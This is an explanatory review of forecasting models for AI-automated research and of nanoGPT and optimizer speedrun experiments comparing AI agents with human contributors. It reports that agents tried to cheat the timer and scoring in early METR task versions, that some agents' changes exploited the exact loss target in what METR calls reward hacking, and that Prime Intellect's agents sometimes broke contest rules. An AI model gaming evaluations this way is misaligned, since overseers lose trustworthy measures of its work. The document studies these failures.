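Better AI raises the human rate of progress in this family, and the rise lasts, whereas the apple-picking model leaves that rate unchanged.

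### AI as a full substitute

Models in the other family begin later, when AI can already do everything a human researcher can. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen from that point if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. If this loop kept accelerating, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

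They illustrate it with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

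Economists express this as the return to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1. If the return is 3, for example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but progress is still fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year.

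Eth and Davidson used estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch estimated the return at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need. The plausible range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that efficiency measures miss, Forethought estimated a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power had always grown each year but would not grow in this scenario. Its conclusion that an explosion was "at least decently likely" therefore rests on a range that extends well above and below the threshold.

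Later models of this kind relaxed some assumptions. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) let AI's share of research labour rise gradually. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added other research sectors and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

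Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for the present, when AI does only part of the work. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take the return to research as 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5).

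To compare this with reality, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the survey figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect that each additional point has added more than the one before.

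### Why one number cannot separate shallow progress from deep

All of these models represent software progress as a single number, which can be the same for a tree stripped from the bottom as for one picked evenly at every height. For example, two copies of a program might each have 60% of their possible improvements left to find. An agent with a reach of 0.4 has found every improvement it can in one copy, while people have found 40% of the improvements at every height in the other.

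A fresh agent of the same kind would find nothing more in the first copy. In the second, it could find 24% of the original improvements (0.4 × 0.6). To predict this difference, a model has to track both the number of improvements left within the agent's reach and the total number left. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model with 33 parameters, represents the research judgement of people and AI separately, but Cunningham and Shetty point out that it too uses a single number for the state of software.

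For the estimates above, Forethought and Epoch AI measured returns to human research and applied them to research by AI. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume in their own calculation that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments form one combined input and all act on existing knowledge in the same way. If today's agents find mostly shallow improvements, the historical returns will overstate what those agents can do alone.

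The objection no longer applies once AI can find everything that people can, and Forethought's scenario starts at that point. Cunningham and Shetty describe the two families as models of early and late self-improvement, and place their own between them, at a stage when agents already advance research by themselves but can't yet replace people. The disagreement is largely about how long that stage lasts. Their model gives no date for its end, because that depends on β and on how many improvements hang in the middle of the tree.

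### How fast the loop can turn

The apple-picking equations don't determine how long a generation takes, which is decisive for the most extreme forecasts. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a factor of 1.2 and a new generation every six months, an agent's reach would grow exponentially at most. If the first generation took six months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 30 months.

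Ord does not think that anything real would become infinite. The formula that economists happened to choose for growth allows only no acceleration or growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Slightly different formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

Forethought concludes that the months needed to train each new leading model would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. It argues that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times the effective computing power.

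Adding more AI researchers may also speed up progress only up to a point. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models wrongly allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some changes before they could try others. Copies of one AI model also tend to think alike, which makes adding more of them less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

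In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts stand. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate once without making it accelerate.

This resembles the apple-picking model's result that a second identical agent adds little, but the cause is different. Trammell's AI researchers could find every improvement if they coordinated better, whereas coordination would not remove the limit on agents in the apple-picking model.

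### Does computing power set the limit?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a software explosion would have to happen without many more chips. If AI researchers can replace experiments with thinking, for instance by choosing and designing tests better, a large number of them could keep progress going. But they would soon be waiting for chips if every idea needs its own large experiment.

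If software progress depends even a little on computing power, adding researchers can speed it up only so much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Davidson, sets out the economists' argument with a standard formula in which labour and computing power are mild complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This would rule out an endless explosion, but a decade of progress would still take only four months.

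Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the dependence from what laboratories bought as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. They estimated that a 1% rise in the relative price of labour led firms to use 2.58% more computing power per employee, which makes the two good substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all.

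They showed that, in the pessimistic case, software progress can run away only if each percentage improvement gets easier to find as algorithms improve. But if that were true, a human staff of fixed size would be enough to cause runaway progress, which they consider fairly implausible.

Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Neither input then limits the other, so the condition is again that each doubling of software efficiency must take less than twice as much research as the last.

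The reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that efficiency gains also go into the leading models, so an experiment close to the frontier still takes the same share of the available computing power. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but a fixed thousandfold saving doesn't change their conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

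The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four firms and assumed that every firm used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. That ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%, though the two figures define research differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed a lot over the decade, the pessimistic estimate could be badly wrong.

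Chips also matter because some algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in pre-training was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. In the apple-picking model, β would then depend on the laboratory's computing power, and agents could keep finding improvements that no longer made their successors much better.

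### Could experiments settle the debate?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data. One common measure of research effort on language models is the number of papers about language, but those models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill estimated returns from published papers, their central figures were above 1. All their estimates fell below 1 after a correction for the share of research spending that goes on computing power, which they put at two-thirds. The same correction applied to Forethought's range of 1 to 4 gives about 0.3 to 1.3, so whether the result is above or below 1 depends on the starting estimate.

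One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the size of the budget affects their discoveries. Others would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much software progress is really due to better data.

The case against running such an experiment now is that present-day agents can do only part of the research. Whether or not a fully capable AI could cause an intelligence explosion, these agents' returns will diminish because they run out of ideas within their reach. The experiment might therefore find a plateau in 2026 and give false reassurance about 2030.

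But the argument applies only to experiments that measure what agents achieve. Ho and Whitfill mainly propose experiments on computing power and data, which could use human researchers. If finding good algorithms requires large experiments, that would probably constrain AI researchers too. Running trials now would also help laboratories work out good methods before they need the answers urgently.

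Trammell's proposed experiment is more vulnerable to the objection. It would have larger and larger groups of agents work on nanoGPT for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. A plateau could mean that the agents coordinated badly, or that they had found all the improvements they were capable of finding. Repeating the test with better coordination tools, and separately with a stronger model, would help distinguish these explanations. If only the stronger model raised the plateau, the apple-picking explanation would fit better.

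## The nanoGPT speedrun: human and AI improvements compared by depth and cost

The nanoGPT speedrun has a public history of what people achieved on one research problem, so researchers can start an agent at any point in that history and compare its results with people's. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 processors and text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The original model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Contestants may change its architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the low-level code that runs on the processors.

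Anyone who beats the best time submits the new code for the maintainer to check, and the next contestant starts from that code. By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

The same code runs at slightly different speeds on different machines, so the maintainer measures how much time the new code saves over the old code on the same machine, then subtracts that from the official record. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the old code took 86.74 seconds when the contestant ran it. The new code took 86.22 seconds, a saving of 0.52, so the official record fell to 85.58. By then, a 0.6% improvement was enough for a record.

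Methods that help such a small model may do nothing for one with 100 billion weights or more, but some do carry over. People developed the optimizer Muon for the contest, and the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were later trained with it.

### How much came from shallow changes

In sorting the 77 records by depth, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Shetty also rated each one for origin.

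| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
| Depth: moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training |
| Depth: deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of an old one | Storing extra information about pairs of neighbouring words |
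| Depth: breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |
| Origin: imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | Switching to the Flash Attention 3 library |
| Origin: adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Skip connections borrowed from computer vision |
| Origin: invented | The core idea came from the contest | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention |

Successive speedups multiply, so two changes that each double the speed make training four times as fast. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and 1.6-fold to invented ones. Their product is about 32, which matches the total of 31 apart from rounding. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a speedup of about 21-fold, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for all deeper changes.

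A shallow change can still speed up training a lot. Record 12 made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently. The tool's developers had done sophisticated work, but the contestant mostly had to switch to it. An agent limited to shallow and moderate changes could be very useful, as long as someone else kept producing things for it to adopt. It might not have reached a 21-fold speedup on its own, because some of the shallow and moderate changes probably depended on deeper ones.

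The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and ideas tend to look more obvious after they have worked. The top rating also requires wide adoption. Muon came early in the contest and has had time to spread, but an equally good idea from early 2026 could not yet have qualified as a breakthrough.

### Why people began to invent more

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but from January 2025 onwards, a third of the records were inventions. Early contestants mostly applied published research, such as better ways to represent the position of each word. Once they had used the obvious published techniques, they had to invent more of their own.

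The cost rose as well. METR estimates that a 1% speedup took about $200 of contestants' labour before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. The early figure is misleadingly low because it leaves out the work of the researchers whose ideas the contestants copied.

Later progress came from many small gains, and no record after the 19th contributed more than 8%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for 16 changes made in 2025, none of which saved more than four seconds. The ten changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes saved about nine.

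Deep ideas came both early and late, however. Muon was record 3, Paired Head Attention was record 58, and the word-pair method was record 62. If people had simply worked from the easiest ideas to the hardest, the deep ones would have come only at the end. Instead, they seem to have taken most of the easy imports first while finding an occasional deep idea throughout.

### The records that credit an AI agent

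Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person:

- Hiverge, from Hiverge AI, improved the way the processors share their work and adjusted the model's skip connections (record 32).
- Locus, from the company Intology, merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel (record 60).
- Aster, from Aster Lab, improved the way a kernel reads and writes memory (record 69).
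- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the lowest learning rate in the schedule and began training on shorter passages of text (record 72).

Station also discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Such a discovery scores low on a scale that rates the depth of ideas, but this kind of careful checking is a large part of research.

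The agents' four records were all shallow or moderate, and none was an invention, but Shetty thought four were too few to judge agents by. If three-quarters of recent human records were shallow or moderate, four chosen at random would all be too about 32% of the time. The agents' results would therefore be unremarkable even if agents were as inventive as people.

It is also unclear how much the agents did by themselves. All four were specialised systems built by teams trying to do well at this kind of work. METR did not know how closely people had directed the agents, how many attempts had failed or how much computing power the agents had used. An agent that found one improvement in a night would be much more impressive than one that needed a thousand attempts and a person to choose among the results.

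In June 2026, Recursive's agents lowered the record time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page. This 3% gain is larger than many recent human ones. At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, matching it with human work would have cost about $7,400. We don't know what Recursive spent, so we can't tell whether its agents were cheaper.

### What a 1% speedup costs people

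METR needed that rate for its July 2026 study of expenditure horizons, the budgets at which people catch up with agents. To find them on the speedrun, METR had to estimate the cost of human progress, because nobody had recorded it at the time.

It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They estimated that six of their records took 5 to 40 hours each, and 142 hours in total. Those six records brought a combined speedup of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours.

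Contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed. One record, a 0.7% improvement, took about 20 hours of looking for a promising idea, then three to five hours of tuning. For another, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked. The contributors said experience had not helped them find improvements faster, because the remaining ideas got scarcer even as their tools and intuitions got better.

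METR then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. METR warned the model about hindsight, since a five-line change may follow weeks of failed experiments. Even so, the model's total for the six records from the interviews was 37% below the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% speedup since record 19. At $150 an hour, based on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

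The estimates for individual records were poor. One contributor reported spending 40 hours on record 46, while the model's estimate, based on the small change in the code, was about 7 hours. METR calls the model's estimates very speculative, and the correction uses only six records.

The true human effort could be much higher, because the figure excludes work by researchers whose papers inspired a record, as well as general thinking about the problem. One contributor reported about 500 hours of such thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of that contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two contributors reported.

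### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments, and could use 32 H100 processors at once. The harness prompted the models to continue because they often declared the work finished without trying very hard.

After seeing agents try to cheat in early versions of the task, METR put the timer and the scoring in files that the agents couldn't edit. The program checked that the model was untrained when the clock started, and it calculated the loss itself instead of accepting a figure from the agent's code.

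Agents could also improve their results by remembering what people had done. METR originally started some runs from record 12, set in November 2024, but in one of them Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a change from a later record. METR excluded those runs from its results. When METR asked the six models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

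Random variation in training times also made the agents' own scores overstate their progress, so METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, had improved their scores during the runs, but the reruns showed that their final programs were no faster than the one they started with.

The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 had a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. These speedups are roughly equal to those from one or two human records.

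At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would bring a speedup of about 4%, well above what any of the agents achieved. On this problem, the agents' returns diminished faster than people's, as the apple-picking model predicts. The newer AI models also made some progress where the older ones had failed, which fits the apple-picking model's prediction of a jump with each better agent.

But METR made only one of these long runs with each model. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from a single idea about the training schedule, which it might have missed in another run. METR's error bands account for timing noise but not for the luck of finding such an idea, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may mean little. METR also didn't give the same model a second $10,000 to continue from its own best program, which would have tested the apple-picking model more directly.

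The starting point also put the agents at a disadvantage. Record 78 already included Station's changes and other work by agents, so some of the improvements that suited them best had already been made. Starting from an earlier record would have avoided this, but the models might have memorized the later ones.

### What the maintainer would accept

METR showed the speedrun's maintainer the ten main changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would have accepted seven but considered only three of them good optimizations. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The table lists six of the ten changes.

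| Change | Agent | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the training schedule and give more of it to the final stage, which uses longer passages | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Average the output layer's weights over recent steps before the final test | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Good |
| Load the training text more efficiently | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Good |
| Let some layers look back less far in the final stage | Opus 4.8 | About 0.6% | Acceptable, but less general |
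| Continue past the end of the schedule until the loss reaches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Too brittle |
| Stop training part of the network when the loss is almost at the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Too brittle |

The brittle changes exploit the contest's exact target of 3.28 and would be of little use to someone training a model for any other purpose. METR regards them as a special case of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The maintainer was more lenient, noting that freezing parts of a network late in training is reasonable when it isn't fitted so closely to one target.

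The maintainer's favourite change was the faster data loading, an engineering improvement similar to those people often contribute. GPT-5.5 found it by measuring how long each training step took and diagnosing the problem. GPT-5.5 also tried many settings at random, and most of the roughly 650 versions of the program it produced varied the same few settings.

The maintainer estimated that acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, the gains were roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could have achieved with about $2,250 and $1,250 of work.

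The gap between passing a test and producing acceptable work also appears outside the speedrun. METR's *Notas de investigación* summarize a March 2026 study of software fixes by AI agents, which found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed automated tests.

But a change's acceptability doesn't show how deep it is, because a conventional adjustment to the schedule can be good code and an original idea can be too fragile to use. Rating the agents' changes on Shetty's scale would better test whether they are shallower than people's, especially if the rater didn't know who had made each one.

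### How much the human estimate matters

The human cost estimate is so uncertain that METR repeated the calculation with two other figures.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon is 120 times as long under the highest estimate as under the lowest. If people can find a 1% speedup for $1,000, they overtake the agents almost immediately, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The $14,400 horizon exceeds METR's limit for a run, so it depends on what the agent would have done with more money.

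METR expects an error in its estimate of the human cost to affect the size of the speedup at the crossing point less than it affects the horizon. We can check this by dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost. For Opus 4.8, this speedup is 1.44% under the highest estimate, 1.32% under the middle one and 0.12% under the lowest. The agents' contribution would therefore look much the same if METR has underestimated the human cost, as it thinks likely, but could be much smaller if METR has overestimated it.

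The horizon also overstates how much money a laboratory would save by using the agent, because the best time to switch from the agent to people comes before the curves cross. METR defines the "cost saving" as what it would cost people to match the agent's progress up to the switch, minus what the agent cost. It considers this a somewhat better measure of economic value but finds the horizon easier to estimate and explain.

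Even the longest horizon is small compared with the total human effort. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun by April 2026, worth around $250,000 at the same wage. It concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in the contest.

### When the curves no longer cross

An expenditure horizon exists only if agents start ahead of people and then fall behind, as they did in RE-Bench and in a 2025 benchmark called PaperBench. Neither benchmark used the point where people overtook agents to measure the agents' ability.

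The July study counts the cost of experiments, which RE-Bench left out of its comparison of spending. It also starts from a program that people had been improving for almost two years, whereas many benchmark problems have easy improvements available. An agent could do well on those problems and still fail to improve a program that experts have already optimized.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models METR tested in July, and later models have done better on related tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a more constrained version of the contest. Strong results on that task were one of the main reasons METR placed Claude Mythos 5.2 well above Fable 5.1. METR was uncertain, but still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The July horizons are therefore out of date as a measure of the best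 agents, but they remain useful as a record of how the curves behaved.

The horizon would no longer exist if an agent's returns stopped diminishing faster than people's. METR writes that if this happened throughout the research that goes into leading models, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. It would then make more sense to report how much an agent must spend for each 1% improvement, as METR already does for people.

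One contest could not establish this. METR chose the speedrun partly because its results are cheap to check and its goal is a single number, and it warns that these conditions can make agents look more useful than they are. By contrast, testing a change to the training of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

No experiment can show directly that two curves never cross, only that they haven't crossed within the experiment's budget. An agent that stayed ahead of people until it had spent $10,000 might still fall behind at $50,000, so researchers would need much longer runs to rule out a plateau.

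The comparison also depends on METR's treatment of human progress as a straight line of 1% per $2,500. The newer agents' progress was roughly logarithmic, so it would always fall behind a straight line eventually. The straight line is reasonable for budgets of a few thousand dollars, because people had already put in work worth $250,000 and a little more would hardly change their returns. But over hundreds of thousands of dollars, people's returns would probably diminish too. METR would then need a human curve that also flattens, and an agent that improved steadily with spending might never fall behind it.

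### When people and agents work together

The July study compares agents working alone with people, but a person with an agent may do better than either. The person could suggest a direction, let the agent tune it, and then discard any brittle results. In principle, people could avoid doing worse with AI by using it only when it helps, but they misjudge when it does. METR cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues as evidence that AI can make people less productive.

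One way to study the division of work is to give agents an idea and see whether they can carry it out. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) contains 19 tasks based on successive speedrun records. In each, the agent gets the code for one record and must reproduce the next improvement, with or without one of three kinds of hint. The gap between its scores with and without a hint indicates how much it depends on being given the idea. This comparison is harder to interpret for newer models because they may have learned the next improvement in training, as METR discovered with record 12.

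In METR's November 2026 pilot, people speeding up a training script with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match eight hours' work with Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task and nobody had to work without AI, which avoids some problems with METR's earlier trials, where developers worked on their own tasks with and without AI. Some of those developers told METR that having AI agents changed the kind of work they attempted, which made the comparison unfair. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably also made developers less willing to work without AI.

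But an eight-hour trial can't show whether the newer model made people permanently faster or just gave them a head start. If Fable 5 found some extra improvements early on and then stopped finding more, as the apple-picking model predicts, its users would save about 3.6 hours however long the project lasted. They would need about 12.4 hours to match 16 hours of work with Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 instead made them 1.8 times as fast throughout, they would need only about 8.9 hours. A trial lasting a few days could distinguish the two, particularly if METR also ran both models on the same script without human help.

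## The optimizer speedrun: agents searching for better training methods

Keller Jordan, one of Muon's developers, created the optimizer speedrun, a newer track of the wall-clock contest. Everyone trains the same 124-million-weight model on the same text, and the score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a validation loss of 3.28. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules that vary its settings during training, the weights' starting values and related hyperparameters such as the learning rate. This excludes improvements such as faster data loading, which can set a record in the wall-clock contest without changing how the model learns.

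The time each step takes doesn't matter, so an optimizer that made every step ten times slower would still set a record if it needed fewer steps. Bakouch (2026), a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, said in the talk *the era of (auto) research* that the track is closer to research because contestants look for the best method however long it takes to run. The drawback is that a winning method may be too slow to use.

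### What Muon does

Most entries start from Muon, so it helps to know how it works. A layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers. At each training step the program computes the gradient, a second grid of the same shape, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each weight. AdamW adjusts each weight according to its own history of gradients, but Muon works on the whole grid:

1. It adds the new gradient to a fading total of earlier ones, called the momentum, so that one unusual batch of text doesn't push the weights too far.
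2. It treats the momentum as a mixture of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength. Mathematicians call these strengths singular values.
3. It sets every strength to about 1 and leaves the patterns themselves alone.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

Muon replaces the momentum UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, removing Σ, which holds the strength of each pattern. Otherwise, a few strong patterns would dominate each update, and the model would learn little from the rest.

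Finding the strengths exactly is slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. Each round turns a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵, where a, b and c are fixed numbers. If they are 2, −1.5 and 0.5, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. A strength of 0.001 about doubles each round, so it reaches only 0.03 after five rounds. Several later improvements to Muon deal with these very weak patterns.

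Muon has spread well beyond the contest. PyTorch now includes it, with an option that lets people reuse a learning rate tuned for AdamW.

### Two agents and 10,000 training runs

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, that worked on the optimizer speedrun for two weeks in spring 2026 on the company's otherwise idle processors. Together they trained the model about 10,000 times and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. Opus 4.7 finished with a record of 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, while the best human record was 2,990.

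The agents could draw on the contest's past records and the proposals people were submitting. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the agents' work, Muon takes 3,500 steps with its reference settings, and the best public record when the agents started was 3,225 steps. The table gives the best result from each stage.

| Stage | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
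| First run | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First run, after the agents exchanged their best ideas | – | 3,205 |
| Second run | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third run | 2,930 | 2,950 |

People overtook both agents after the second run. The third run gained another 100 or so steps, but its programs relied heavily on methods that people had published in the meantime. About 20 of the steps Opus 4.7 gained came from a thorough clean-up, in which it removed parts of its program that made it worse and retuned some others.

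Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and at combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. Its staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but sometimes to correct agents that had broken the contest's rules or become stuck on one method. The agents had taken their goal to be beating 3,500 steps, so in an important early correction, staff explained that they should keep improving on each new record.

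The final lead over people was only 2%, and part of it may have little practical use. In both agents' best programs, the learning-rate schedule ran past the point where the model reached the target. For example, Opus 4.7 set the schedule for 3,050 steps, but the model reached the target of 3.28 at around step 2,920. The contest allows this, but someone who wanted the best possible model would probably let the schedule finish.

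### When the agents had to be original

Between the first and second runs, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so the agents could no longer just recombine the leaderboard, published papers and their own earlier results. They produced a fairly broad range of ideas, but neither agent improved on the baseline with any of them.

This is unusually direct evidence for the apple-picking model. The same two agents made steady gains when they could use known ideas and none when they couldn't, as we'd expect if they could find few useful ideas beyond those in the existing literature.

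But contributors to the wall-clock contest told METR that most new ideas fail for people too. No human researchers worked under the same novelty check, so we don't know how well they would have done in the same time.

The agents may also have rejected some good ideas by testing them badly. When they tried an unfamiliar optimizer, they didn't always retune the learning rate first. GPT-5.5 sometimes ended a run before the learning rate had finished falling, which can make a method look worse than it is. These habits hurt new ideas most, because people have already worked out good settings for the old ones. Prime Intellect wasn't convinced that all the abandoned directions should have been dropped.

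A lot also depends on what counts as new. Some of the most useful human ideas on this track were small changes to Muon, and a strict enough novelty check might have excluded them too.

### How MuonEq and Contra-Muon reached the agents

*MuonEq* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes one of these small changes. In Muon, a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds leaves the weakest patterns unfinished. MuonEq first rescales each row of the momentum to the same size. This usually brings the patterns' strengths closer together, so the same number of rounds gets nearer to the intended result. Rescaling the rows of a matrix is a classical technique, and the new part was doing it at this point in Muon. MuonEq consistently beat plain Muon on models with 130 million, 350 million and 1 billion weights.

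Opus 4.7 found MuonEq through a similar method, NorMuon, which rescales the update after the Newton–Schulz rounds instead of before. The agent had come across NorMuon about 15 hours into its first run, while reading code from the other speedrun tracks, and listed it to try later. When NorMuon brought a modest gain, Opus 4.7 started a helper agent to look for more ideas. The helper found MuonEq among the contest's public proposals and described it as the same idea applied earlier in the calculation.

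GPT-5.5 tried NorMuon early but took another 74 hours to try MuonEq. The two methods differ mainly in whether the rescaling comes before or after the Newton–Schulz rounds, so a researcher who understood why NorMuon worked might have tried the other order the same day.

A contestant called Nilin proposed Contra-Muon in *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon* (2026). Muon gives weak and strong patterns updates of the same size, but the strong ones still reduce the loss more, because each pattern's effect on the loss is roughly its strength multiplied by the size of its update. Contra-Muon gives weak patterns larger updates than strong ones by enlarging Muon's update and then subtracting a fraction of the original momentum. The table shows each pattern's approximate effect on the loss, relative to the strongest pattern, with Contra-Muon at its full setting.

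| Strength of the pattern | Ordinary momentum | Muon | Contra-Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Nilin also proposed Soft-Muon, which gives weak patterns smaller updates than Muon does. Nilin set a record of 3,030 steps by using two seemingly opposite methods, moving from Contra-Muon to Soft-Muon during training.

Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon more or less by accident. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals during a run, but when Prime Intellect restarted Opus 4.7 after it had stopped working, it downloaded the latest proposals, which included Contra-Muon. Contra-Muon later became part of both agents' final programs. Its code is very short, and the agents could easily have written it themselves, but they lacked a reason to try it.

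An agent in an earlier case study seems to have come up with something close to MuonEq by itself. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave it an open question about Muon, which stores one extra number for each weight where AdamW stores two. They asked whether the saved memory could be used to improve Muon. The agent worked for more than 20 hours without human help and ran more than 40 experiments on a 124-million-weight model, changing one thing at a time.

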